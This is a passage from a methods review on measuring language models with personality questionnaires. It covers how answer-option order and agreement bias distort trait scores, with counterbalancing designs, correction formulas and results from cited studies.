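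A better explanation is that Gupta and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt makes a detectable difference to scores, while Huang and colleagues tested whether scores vary less between prompts than between people. A shift of 0.16 that is ten times its standard error fails the first test because it is detectable, but passes the second because it is much smaller than 0.7, the standard deviation of people's Conscientiousness scores.

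Scoring differences would widen the gap further if Gupta's group did not reverse the scores of reverse-keyed items. Any general rise in agreement would then fully affect its results, whereas it mostly cancels out in the ordinary BFI trait scores that Huang's group reports.

Huang and colleagues put many items into each prompt, which may also have reduced the effect of option order. Sandhan and colleagues found that answers depend less on option order when earlier items and answers are in the context.

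Judging the effect of option order against human variation understates how much it matters for comparing models, because models differ from one another much less than people do. In Huang and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 4.15 on Conscientiousness and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro averaged 4.08. That difference of 0.07 is less than half the effect of option order on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so anyone who tested the two models with different option orders could easily rank them incorrectly.

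Two of the four models do poorly even by the human standard. These are the standard deviations over the same 2,500 settings:

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-1.0-Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

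GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied more than Llama-3.1-8B's on four of the five traits, and more than people's do on three, although Huang and colleagues describe GPT-4-Turbo as consistent and Llama as less so. Their conclusion that the models are consistent is well supported only for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-1.0-Pro.

A small number of reversed scores might account for some of GPT-4-Turbo's variation. Outliers made up 5.6% of its settings. If it scored 4.7 on Conscientiousness in all the other settings and the reverse, 1.3, in the outliers, its mean would be 4.51 and its standard deviation 0.78, close to the actual 4.50 and 0.80. The same calculation doesn't work for Openness, where the mean is too close to 3 for a reversal to make much difference, so reversed scores can't be the whole explanation.

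### A scale where nothing cancels

Some clinical questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so any shift towards one end of the scale directly changes the total score. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) provides an example with the Beck Depression Inventory. It has 21 questions, each with four answers numbered from 0 to 3, so the total can range from 0 to 63. Higher numbers indicate more severe depression.

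The researchers gave the inventory to GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Qwen model, with each question in its own prompt and a temperature of 1.0. The models answered as men and women identified only by a title and a name. Each model gave 5,250 answers, enough for 250 complete questionnaires. The researchers first listed the options in the usual order. They then reversed and renumbered the options, so that 3 stood for the least depressed answer, and converted the results back to the original scale.

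In the usual order, Qwen's score was in the normal range, GPT-4o mini's indicated a mild mood disturbance, and Llama's indicated moderate depression. With the options reversed, GPT-4o mini and Llama scored significantly lower, enough to change their severity categories. Qwen scored slightly higher.

A preference for later options or for higher numbers would explain the results for GPT-4o mini and Llama. It would lead both models towards the depressed answers in the usual order and away from those answers in the reversed order. Qwen's small change fits a weak preference for earlier options or lower numbers. The experiment doesn't show whether position or number was responsible.

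A researcher who had used only the usual option order could have reported that Llama shows signs of moderate depression, but the scores from the reversed order would have contradicted this.

### When averaging over orders changes little

The most recent check gave a less dramatic result, on a task less like a personality test. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had one AI call write an argument for an opinion and a second call read the argument and report the opinion. The opinions were about 112 debating propositions, on a five-point scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". GPT-4o-mini recovered the original opinion in 57% of cases.

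To test whether position bias was the cause, the researchers ran the reading step five times with the options in random order and averaged the probabilities. This didn't substantially improve the result, and neither did worked examples or an instruction to choose the wording before the letter. The only substantial improvement came from having a newer model, GPT-5.4, check its own work and use more reasoning, which raised its rate from 59% to 77.5%.

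The errors suggest why shuffling the options helped little. GPT-4o-mini recovered "Agree strongly" 93% of the time and "Disagree strongly" 78%, but "Agree" only 11% and "Disagree" 31%. It did well on both strong opinions and badly on both moderate ones, whereas a preference for one end of the list would have helped with one strong opinion and hurt with the other. Across the nine models in the study, one of the main errors was reading a moderate opinion as a strong one on the same side. This error has more to do with how models write and interpret arguments than with where the options are.

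The check also can't show how often changing the option order changed an answer, because it measures only whether the average over five orders is more accurate than the answer from a single order.

Liu and colleagues shuffled the options only for GPT-4o-mini, although their study included GPT-5.4. The other models in the direct tests described here are from 2024 or earlier, and even among them the changes varied by model and template. None of these figures can be used to correct a current model's scores, so a tester has to run the reversed order with their own model, questionnaire and prompt.

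## Choosing a set of option orders and analysing the answers

A tester who gives a questionnaire with the answer options in forward and then reverse order will often get two different scores for the same trait, and neither order is the correct one. Testers usually deal with this by averaging the scores over several orders. The choice of orders depends on the kind of position bias the tester wants to detect and how many calls the budget allows.

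### Schemes for a five-point scale

Counterbalancing means using a planned set of option orders so that each option appears equally often in each compared position. In the table below, 12345 stands for the usual list from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly". Rotating this list by moving the first option to the end each time gives the orders 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234.

| Scheme | Calls per item | Calls for the BFI-44 | What it balances | Natural sequence |
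|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversed | 2 | 88 | 1 against 5, and 2 against 4 | kept in both |
| Five rotations | 5 | 220 | every option once in every place | broken at one point in four of the five |
| Five rotations and their reversals | 10 | 440 | every option twice in every place, in both directions | broken at one point in eight of the ten |
| Random shuffles | one per shuffle | 44 per shuffle | every place, but only on average | nearly always lost |
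| All permutations | 120 | 5,280 | every place and every combination of neighbours | kept in 2 of the 120 |

Reversal adds only one more order to test and keeps the options in sequence. Song and colleagues used it for the BFI-44 and for a 40-item questionnaire on values. In the values prompt, the model had to reply with an option's exact phrase, such as "Very much like me", so reversing the list moved the options without changing what any letter or number meant.

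Running every permutation is rarely worthwhile, and for the IPIP-NEO-300 it would take 36,000 calls. Zheng and colleagues used rotations instead for exam questions, and got similar results from other small sets of orders in which each option appeared under each letter once.

The objection to rotation is that it makes the scale awkward to read. The order 34512 starts with "Neither agree nor disagree" and puts "Agree strongly" next to "Disagree strongly". *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that models cope with this. Six open models graded texts on a five-point scale, which was shown in its five rotations and their reversals, with each score moved together with its description. Compared with ten readings in the usual order, averaging over these orders significantly raised agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons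 and never significantly lowered it. If the broken sequences had confused the models, agreement should have fallen. A personality scale might suffer more, because its options are short phrases and these grading scales had full descriptions.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model's answer to "Is talkative" would be 5 if it depended only on the statement. With probability 0.4, though, the model picks whatever is listed first. If "Disagree strongly" comes first, the mean answer is

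0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

If "Agree strongly" comes first, the habit produces the same answer as the content of the statement, and the mean is 5.0. The average of the two orders is 4.2, which does not depend on which end of the scale the tester listed first but is 0.8 below the answer based on content.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let c be the content-based answer, w the probability that position decides instead, and h the mean score of the options that position picks in a given order. The mean answer in that order is (1 − w)c + wh. A place that holds score s in one order holds 6 − s in the reversed order, so the two values of h always add up to 6, whichever place the model favours. Their average is 3, and therefore

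average over both orders = (1 − w)c + 3w

Across five rotations, each position holds each score from 1 to 5 once, so a model that always picks the same position averages 3. Averaging across the orders therefore removes the direction of the bias but pulls the score towards the midpoint. Reverse-keying doesn't correct this, because a 3 is still a 3 after rescoring.

This shrinkage can create differences between models. Suppose two models have the same content-based answer of 4.5, but position determines 10% of the first model's answers and 40% of the second's. Their averages would be 4.35 and 3.90, and a reader could conclude that the second model is less talkative. If position determined every answer, every trait score would be 3. The base models in the census experiment came close to this, with nearly uniform answers after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders.

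### Estimating the bias from the gap

The two orders also contain information about w, which the average throws away. If the model's habit is to pick the first option, the habit contributes a 1 in one order and a 5 in the other, so

agree-first mean − disagree-first mean = 4w

In the example, the gap is 1.6 and w is 0.4. The tester can then solve the earlier equation for the content-based answer:

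c = (average − 3w) ÷ (1 − w) = (4.2 − 1.2) ÷ 0.6 = 5

A habit of picking the last option produces a gap of −4w, so the tester uses the absolute value of the gap. The tester must calculate the gap from the answers before reverse-keying, because in a trait score the gaps on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have opposite signs and partly cancel.

The correction depends on three assumptions: the habit always favours the same end of the list, the content-based answer is the same in both orders, and w is the same for all the items the tester averages. The third is doubtful, because position tends to matter most when a model has no strong preference between the options.

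Suppose half the items have a content-based answer of 5 and no position bias, and the other half have a content-based answer of 3 and a w of 0.8. The true mean is 4. The average over both orders is also 4, because the bias shrinks scores towards 3 and the biased items are already at 3. But the overall gap is 1.6, so the formula gives a w of 0.4 and wrongly raises the score to 4.67. Correcting each item separately would avoid this error, but it requires accurate means for every item in both orders. That is practical with token probabilities, but repeated sampling would take many samples per item. Publishing only the corrected score would be risky with either method, so the tester should report the uncorrected average and use the correction to check how much shrinkage there could be.

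A general tendency to agree produces no gap between the two orders, since the model agrees in both. Detecting it requires items keyed in opposite directions, which Meyer and colleagues scored separately for this purpose.

### Preferences that reversal can't reveal

"Neither agree nor disagree" is third in both the original and the reversed order. A model that favours the middle of the list therefore gives the neutral answer in both, and the gap is zero. The table shows the mean answers of two models, one that tends to pick the first option and one that tends to pick the third. Both have a content-based answer of 5 and a w of 0.4.

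| Order | Habit of picking the first option | Habit of picking the third option |
|---|---|---|
| 12345 (original) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 54321 (reversed) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 23451 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 34512 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 45123 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 51234 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The rotations show that the second model's answers depend on option order, though from the first two rows alone it looks like a steady, fairly talkative respondent whose answers don't. Reversal also misses a model that picks the first and last options equally often because of their position, since the two effects cancel. A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that position doesn't matter.

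With all five rotations, the tester can count how often the model picks each place. A model that chooses only by content picks each place 20% of the time, whatever its personality. The model with the first-option habit picks the first place 52% of the time and each of the others 12%. If there is at least one place that position never favours, w equals 1 minus five times the smallest share, here 1 − 5 × 0.12 = 0.4. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which place the model prefers.

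Position preferences differ between models. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time.

### Does averaging shrink the score or recover it?

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, prove that averaging over a full set of rotations recovers a model's true probabilities exactly, with no shrinkage. They assume that each position raises or lowers the probability of whichever option is there by a fixed amount. Probabilities must sum to 1, so these amounts sum to zero and cancel in the average.

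The worked example fits that assumption too, even though the two seem to conflict. The model there chooses option 5 with probability 1.0 when it is listed first and 0.6 otherwise. That is the same as a true probability of 0.68, plus 0.32 in first place or minus 0.08 in any other. On this reading, the model's real answer is spread over the scale, with 0.68 on option 5 and 0.08 on each of the others, and its true mean is 4.2. On the earlier reading, the real answer is 5 and the other choices come from habit. Both readings predict the same data in every rotation, so collecting more rotations can't show which is right. The tester can safely report that the average is 4.2 and that position affects the answers.

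Zheng and colleagues' formula, in which a prior preference multiplies the preference for the content, makes a different prediction. With two options, a content preference of 0.8 to 0.2, and a prior of 0.9 to 0.1 for the letter A, the preferred option gets a probability of 0.97 when it is labelled A and 0.31 when it is labelled B. The ordinary average is 0.64, well below 0.8. If the tester instead multiplies each option's probabilities from the two orders, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1, the preferred option gets exactly 0.8. With five rotations, the same method uses the fifth root.

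The formula also allows a procedure that needs fewer calls, which Zheng and colleagues call PriDe. They estimated the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and then used it to correct the answers to the rest, which they asked only once. On the IPIP-NEO-300, rotating the options on 30 items and asking the other 270 once would take 420 calls instead of 1,500. But the correction is accurate only to the extent that the prior is the same for all items, and it needs token probabilities.

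Another way to combine the orders is by majority vote, as in *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests. If the five rotations produce 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1, the vote gives 5 and the mean gives 3.6. Voting avoids shrinkage when the model chooses by content in most orders. However, it treats a 5 chosen in all five rotations the same as a 5 chosen in only three, and it produces no winner if the model always picks the first position, since the answers are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is usually better for a trait score, with the separate answers kept for inspection.

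### Planned orders or random ones

Random shuffling puts each option in each place equally often only in the long run. In five independent shuffles, the chance that a given option appears exactly once in each place is under 4%. The score of the first-listed option has a variance of 2 across shuffles, so for a model with the first-option habit, the error left after n shuffles has a standard deviation of w√(2/n). With w at 0.4 and five shuffles, the standard deviation is 0.25 points. For a trait score over eight items, it falls to 0.09 if each item gets its own shuffles, but stays at 0.25 if all the items share the same five. Five planned rotations take the same number of calls and leave no such error.

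Planned orders can have little advantage over random ones in practice. Xu and colleagues compared ten planned orders with ten random ones, found no significant difference in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and concluded that a few random orders are enough. But they measured correlation with human ratings over hundreds of texts, which doesn't change when an error shifts all the scores by the same amount. On a personality test, such an error could change the trait score. Planned orders also let the tester compare answers to the same item across orders and give each position equal weight, so there is little reason to prefer random ones.

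### Orders before repeats

At temperature zero, repeating the same prompt produces almost the same answers and so adds almost no information. Xu and colleagues found that ten repeats of a single order achieved 8% of the improvement from ten planned orders, while three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%.

At temperature 1, repeats do reduce sampling noise, but they leave the effect of the order untouched. A simple model separates the two. For item i, order o and repeat r,

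answer = μ + itemᵢ + orderₒ + (item × order)ᵢₒ + noiseᵢₒᵣ

The order term is the amount by which an order raises or lowers all the answers. The item-by-order term covers items that react differently from the rest, and the noise is what varies between identical calls. If V stands for the variance of each term, a score that averages I fixed items over O randomly drawn orders, with R repeats of each, has an error variance of

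V(order)/O + V(item × order)/(I × O) + V(noise)/(I × O × R)

The number of repeats appears only in the last term, which depends only on the total number of calls. Suppose a trait has eight items with ten calls each, and the variances are 0.04 for order, 0.30 for item by order, and 0.45 for noise.

| Orders × repeats | Standard error of the trait score | Standard error from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
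| 1 × 10 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 2 × 5 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 5 × 2 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The last column shows the error a tester would report from the variation between repeats alone. For the design with one option order, this is less than a third of the real error.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found errors of this kind in real data. In studies of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Messing also compared ways of using a fixed number of calls on exam questions. Adding new questions reduced the error most. Once every question had been used, averaging over different prompts reduced it further, to about half that of a single prompt at the larger numbers of calls. A personality test has no new questions to add, because the tester already asks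 every item.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, reaches the same conclusion with simulated ratings of students' writing. Reliability was about .93 across repeated runs of one prompt, but only .74 when prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised the .74 to .78, while one run with each of four prompts raised it to .84. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds that repeats can reduce one part of the noise between calls, but another part depends only on the total budget.

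Order and wording do not always matter much. In Messing's safety ratings, differences in prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and most of the variance came from the choice of rating model. The tester can run a small pilot to find out how much they matter. A sensible plan for the BFI-44 is to run all five rotations once and then, at temperature 1, run them all again, which takes 440 calls. The second pass lets the tester separate the item-by-order term from noise, which is impossible with one answer per item and order. If the budget allows more calls, the tester can add the reversed rotations or vary another part of the prompt, as Ishikura and colleagues did when they crossed scale direction with two other features.

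### Fitting the model and reporting uncertainty

The formula above treats orders as random draws from a larger set. With two orders or five planned rotations, it is better to treat order as a fixed effect and estimate the difference between the orders directly. A variance estimated from so few levels is almost worthless. In Kishore's simulation, the variance between four prompts was 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, the model for planned orders is

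answer ~ order + (1 | item) + (1 | item:order)

The tester should fit the statistical model to the answers before reverse-keying, for the same reason as with the gap. The model treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, so Kishore recommends checking the results against a model for ordered categories if many answers are at the ends of the scale, which is common with flattering items.

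For two orders, a paired comparison is simpler. Suppose the answers to eight items change by 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1 points when the tester reverses the scale. The mean change is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 1.82 based on the t-distribution. Eight items leave the mean change uncertain, so it makes sense to estimate it from all 44.

Ten answers to "Is talkative" all concern one item, so they don't count as ten independent observations. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times, should therefore draw whole items with all their answers. The resulting interval describes how the result might change with other items of the same kind. If the tester only wants to describe the model's score on this particular questionnaire, the items are fixed, and the interval should cover only the orders and the noise. The report should state which interval it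 gives.

### Averages that hide changed answers

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, shows how much we can miss by looking only at an average. The study used KoBBQ, a set of Korean questions about social groups. Many of the questions give too little information for an answer, so the correct option is the one that means "unknown". Han gave a safety-trained model 1,506 of these questions at temperature zero, with the three options in all three rotations, and analysed the 1,402 that had a usable answer every time. Dropping the others was necessary because, when a rotation is missing, each option no longer appears equally often in each position. On a personality test, where every item counts towards the score, it would be better to retry the missing answer.

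The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first, 95.4% when it came second and 95.2% when it came third. With a single fixed rotation, the overall rate was off by only 0.21 percentage points. The model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer on 7.8% of the questions, or about 109, when the option order changed, but switches in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the overall rate.

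Even the small error in the total could change whether the model passed. Han had decided in advance that the model would pass if it chose "unknown" at least 93% of the time. Across ten ways of assigning rotations to the full set of 8,139 questions, the rate ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, and the model passed in two of the ten.

KoBBQ's options have no natural order, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to a Likert scale, but changes in individual answers can still cancel out on one. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) formally distinguishes giving answers that never depend on the order from favouring no position overall. The first guarantees the second, but a model that favours no position overall can still change its answers when the order changes. These changes have far fewer chances to cancel out in a trait score based on eight items than in a total over thousands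 of questions. Along with the score, the tester should therefore report how many items changed, by how many points, and how many changed between identical runs.

### Asking without a list

If the list of options causes the trouble, the tester could let the model answer in its own words. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the 44 BFI items as open questions beginning "To what extent do you...". GPT-4-Turbo answered each question separately, in a sentence, at temperature zero, and a second call to the same model rated the answer from 1 to 5.

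They compared this with the ordinary BFI by reversing the scale in each and measuring agreement with weighted kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the BFI, 16 of the 44 answers changed and kappa was 0.401. With the open questions, 6 ratings changed and kappa was 0.877.

However, the two figures measure different things. For the BFI, the researchers reversed the scale that the model used to describe itself, whereas for the open questions they reversed the scale that the rater used. The model also chose from a list when answering the open questions, because the prompt told it to include one of the words "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". When the researchers reversed the order of those words, the chosen word changed in 8 answers. They counted one of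 these as consistent, because "I never generate" disrespectful text and "I always strive" to be respectful mean much the same. Kappa was 0.730, which is still better than 0.401, but the improvement is smaller than in the headline comparison.

Open answers also need a rater, and the rater can have the same position bias. When Llama-3-8B rated the answers, its ratings before and after the scale was reversed agreed with a kappa of only 0.279. BART, an older kind of model, avoids this problem because it compares the sentence with each possible rating separately instead of choosing from a list. However, its ratings correlated less strongly with those of three human raters (0.70 to 0.81) than GPT-4-Turbo's did (0.83 to 0.88).

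The rewriting changed the content of the questions as well as their format. For example, "Does things efficiently" became a question about how efficiently the model uses its training dataset. Scores from such items can't be compared with human BFI norms. If they differ from the model's ordinary BFI scores, the difference could come from the new wording, the open format or the rater.

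## What randomised option order leaves in a trait score

Averaging over option orders cancels a model's preference for a position in the list, but not a preference for the word "agree". A model that answers "Agree a little" to nearly every statement will do so whether that option comes second or fourth, so its scores will look stable across orders.

### Splitting the answers into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues use a short equation to separate the trait from the bias. They write a respondent's answer x to an item as

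x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The respondent's trait level is θ, and b is the directional response bias, which is positive for yea-saying and negative for a tendency to disagree.

Over many items the errors roughly average out. With F for the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R for the mean answer to the reverse-keyed ones, both before rescoring,

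F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them the same way. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b, and adding them removes θ:

θ = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

b = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

Suppose a model's mean answer is 4.2 on the forward-keyed Extraversion items and 2.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait level is then 3.7 and its bias is 0.5. A model that answers 5 to everything has a mean of 5 on both sets of items, which gives an estimated trait level of 3 and a bias of 2.

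In this equation, θ covers everything that depends on what the items say, so it includes a preference for flattering answers as well as any real trait. This helps explain why, in the experiment by Salecha and colleagues described earlier, larger batches moved GPT-4's scores only about half as far when every item was reverse-keyed. On such a scale, the trait score is θ − b. If larger batches made GPT-4 both agree more and give more flattering answers, the extra agreement would have lowered its scores on the four traits where a high score is flattering. The scores would then have moved less even if the preference for flattering answers was just as strong.

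### How much bias reaches the trait score

An ordinary trait score combines both kinds of item after rescoring. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items,

trait score = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + b(1 − 2p)

The bias cancels only if exactly half the items are reverse-keyed. The table shows what remains for a model with a b of 0.5.

| Scale | Items (reverse-keyed) | 1 − 2p | Bias left in the score |
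|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 Openness | 10 (2) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| BFI-44 Extraversion, Neuroticism | 8 (3) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| BFI-44 Conscientiousness, Agreeableness | 9 (4) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 Neuroticism | 60 (27) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Anxiety in the 120-item version | 4 (0) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same bias adds 0.30 to Openness and 0.06 to Agreeableness, so a model with equal levels of both traits would score about a quarter of a point higher on Openness than on Agreeableness. Adding more option orders or repeated runs would not change this.

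Dropping the reverse-keyed items increases the bias in the score. Contreras found that models also tended to agree with the reverse-keyed Extraversion items of the BFI-44, so scored the trait from the forward-keyed items alone. That sets p to zero and raises the bias from a quarter of b to all of it. Contreras plots the scores relative to the average of the 25 models, which removes any bias they share, but a model that agrees more than the others will still look more extraverted.

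A better solution is to give forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equal weight. The tester rescores the reverse-keyed answers, averages each kind separately, and takes the mean of the two averages, which is the estimate of θ above. On BFI-44 Openness, this puts half the weight on two items, "Prefers work that is routine" and "Has few artistic interests". If the items have independent errors of the same size, the standard error rises by 25%. This modest increase is worth accepting to remove a bias of 0.30, although any peculiarity in the wording of those two items now affects the score more.

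### Agreement with opposite statements

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that models need such a correction. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the International Personality Item Pool and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured "agree bias" as the mean of the forward-keyed answers minus the mean of the rescored reverse-keyed answers, which equals 2b.

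The average person scored close to zero on this measure of the tendency to agree with opposite statements. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5 (b = 0.75), and few people in the sample were that extreme. GPT-4 scored 0.6 (b = 0.3), which was higher than 89% of people.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that training may have caused this, because the people who rate a model's replies may prefer replies that agree with them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes this kind of agreement, known as sycophancy, from a general tendency to agree with statements. A sycophantic model adapts to the user's beliefs, but a questionnaire item normally doesn't reveal them.

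*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite bias. The models it tested favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing with the question, and they showed no systematic tendency to agree. In English, replacing the neutral answers A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. If a tester had asked only questions where "no" meant disagreement, the models' preference for the word would have looked like a tendency to disagree.

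The size of the bias also depends on how the tester asks. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer a 68-item workplace survey as 100 real Lithuanian employees. They tested GPT-6 Luna as an ordinary text model and through an interface that returns a probability for each answer. Its tendency to agree exceeded that of the human respondents by 0.53 human standard deviations in the text test and by 1.48 in the probability test. The interface may not be the cause, because the prompts and sampling settings also differed and the two services may not run exactly the same model. Still, a tester can't assume that a value of b measured with one procedure applies to another.

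### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues tested whether models differ mainly in their traits or in this bias. Their panel included 46 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model answered every item of the IPIP-NEO-300 in a fresh context. The human answers came from an existing sample of 20,993 people.

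For each trait, the researchers calculated F and R for every respondent, then correlated the two across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in how anxious they are, those who agree most with "Worry about things" will agree least with statements about staying calm, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, those who give high answers to one kind of item will also give high answers to the other, and the correlation will be positive. When the trait θ and the bias b are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of b minus the variance of θ.

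| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

Five models gave the same number for every item, which raises the correlations. The middle column excludes these models, and all five correlations are still clearly positive.

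The correlation r can be converted into the share of variation that comes from bias:

variance of b ÷ (variance of b + variance of θ) = (1 + r) ÷ 2

This gives 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people. Excluding the five models that never varied their answers lowers the models' range to about 78% to 87%.

Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against explanations based on training models to please, which should have pushed them all towards agreement. Training could still be a cause, since companies train their models differently. Because the models lean in different directions, subtracting the same correction from every model's score would make some scores worse.

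### Are larger models less biased?

Among the open-weight models, the absolute size of the bias fell slightly as the number of parameters rose, with correlations of −.14 to −.25 across the five traits, but none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about ±.29 to be significant, so this is weak evidence that model size makes no difference.

The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant on Agreeableness and Neuroticism. Their median bias matched the human median on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and was about twice the human median on Openness and Extraversion.

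Meyer and colleagues also averaged the absolute bias over 14 personality and risk instruments. The mean was 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight models, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure understates people's bias, because averaging the answers of thousands of people cancels yea-sayers against nay-sayers as well as removing random error. Comparing medians overstates it, because random error inflates an individual's apparent bias. A fair comparison would fall somewhere between the two.

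The researchers treat the results for the proprietary models as descriptive because there are only ten. They collected the data in April and May 2026, when OpenAI's entries were GPT-5.4 models. The figure of 81% to 90% therefore describes a panel made up mostly of small open-weight models, half of them with no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. A tester can't infer from it how biased a current commercial model is.

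### A share of variation is not a share of a score

Didenko and colleagues restate the same figure as the share of variance that bias explains "in language models", without saying that this is variance between models. A reader could also conclude that 81% to 90% of any one model's score is bias, which doesn't follow.

Suppose four models have true Agreeableness levels of 3.9, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.1, and biases of −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The variance is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the bias, so bias accounts for 96% of the variation between the models. All four are still clearly agreeable. If 40% of the items were reverse-keyed, their trait scores would be wrong by only 0.1, because most of the bias would cancel.

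This is also an objection to the comparison with people. Human traits vary widely, but chatbots may resemble one another because companies train them towards similar behaviour. A small spread in θ produces a high bias share even when the biases are moderate.

The objection can't explain all the results. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which a shared helpful and agreeable character would not produce. The clustering is consistent with many models barely responding to the content of the items. For a particular model, though, the estimates of θ and b are more informative than the panel's variance share.

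### Why a biased scale looks reliable

If some models tend to agree with items regardless of content and others tend to disagree, a scale without reverse-keyed items can have a high Cronbach's alpha even if the models don't differ on the trait. Including reverse-keyed items prevents this, because after rescoring they correlate negatively with the forward-keyed items.

If the models differ only in how readily they agree, and any two items correlate at c before rescoring, the average correlation after rescoring is

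c × [(forward-keyed items − reverse-keyed items)² − n] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

where n is the total number of items. The next table applies this to a ten-item scale with a c of 0.61.

| Reverse-keyed items out of 10 | Average correlation | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .61 | .94 |
| 2 | .18 | .68 |
| 3 | .04 | .30 |
| 4 | −.04 | −.64 |
| 5 | −.07 | −1.74 |

An alpha of .94 would normally pass as excellent, although in this example there is no difference in the trait to measure.

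Real answers from models follow a similar pattern. Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments that measure attitudes to risk, some of which are questionnaires and some choices between gambles. A gamble item is reverse-keyed when the risky choice is option A instead of option B. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was .61, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one alpha was as low as −.52.

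Across all 29 instruments, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95). The relationship was weaker in human answers (r = −.41), so the instruments alone don't explain the models' result. Published alphas from unbalanced scales are therefore poor evidence that models have consistent traits.

High alphas can mislead on a balanced questionnaire as well. Sühr and colleagues had each model answer the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI-44, as 100 different personas. With a fresh context for each item, alpha averaged .85 for Llama 2 and .90 for GPT-4, compared with .87 for people. But factor analysis showed that every model's answers fitted the questionnaire's assumed structure badly. Half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-keyed, so a general tendency to agree shouldn't produce a high alpha once those items are rescored.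 Either the answers reflected real differences between the personas, or the researchers calculated alpha from the raw answers. Their description of the reliability analysis doesn't mention rescoring.

### What the reversed-option condition shows

Meyer and colleagues repeated the reliability analysis under ten conditions, varying whether items shared a context, whether they read the written answer or the token probabilities, and whether the options came in the usual or the reverse order. The correlation, originally −.95, ranged from −.83 to −.95 across these conditions, so neither a fresh context nor a reversed scale removed the pattern. They tested the proprietary models only in the standard condition, so this result covers only the open-weight models.

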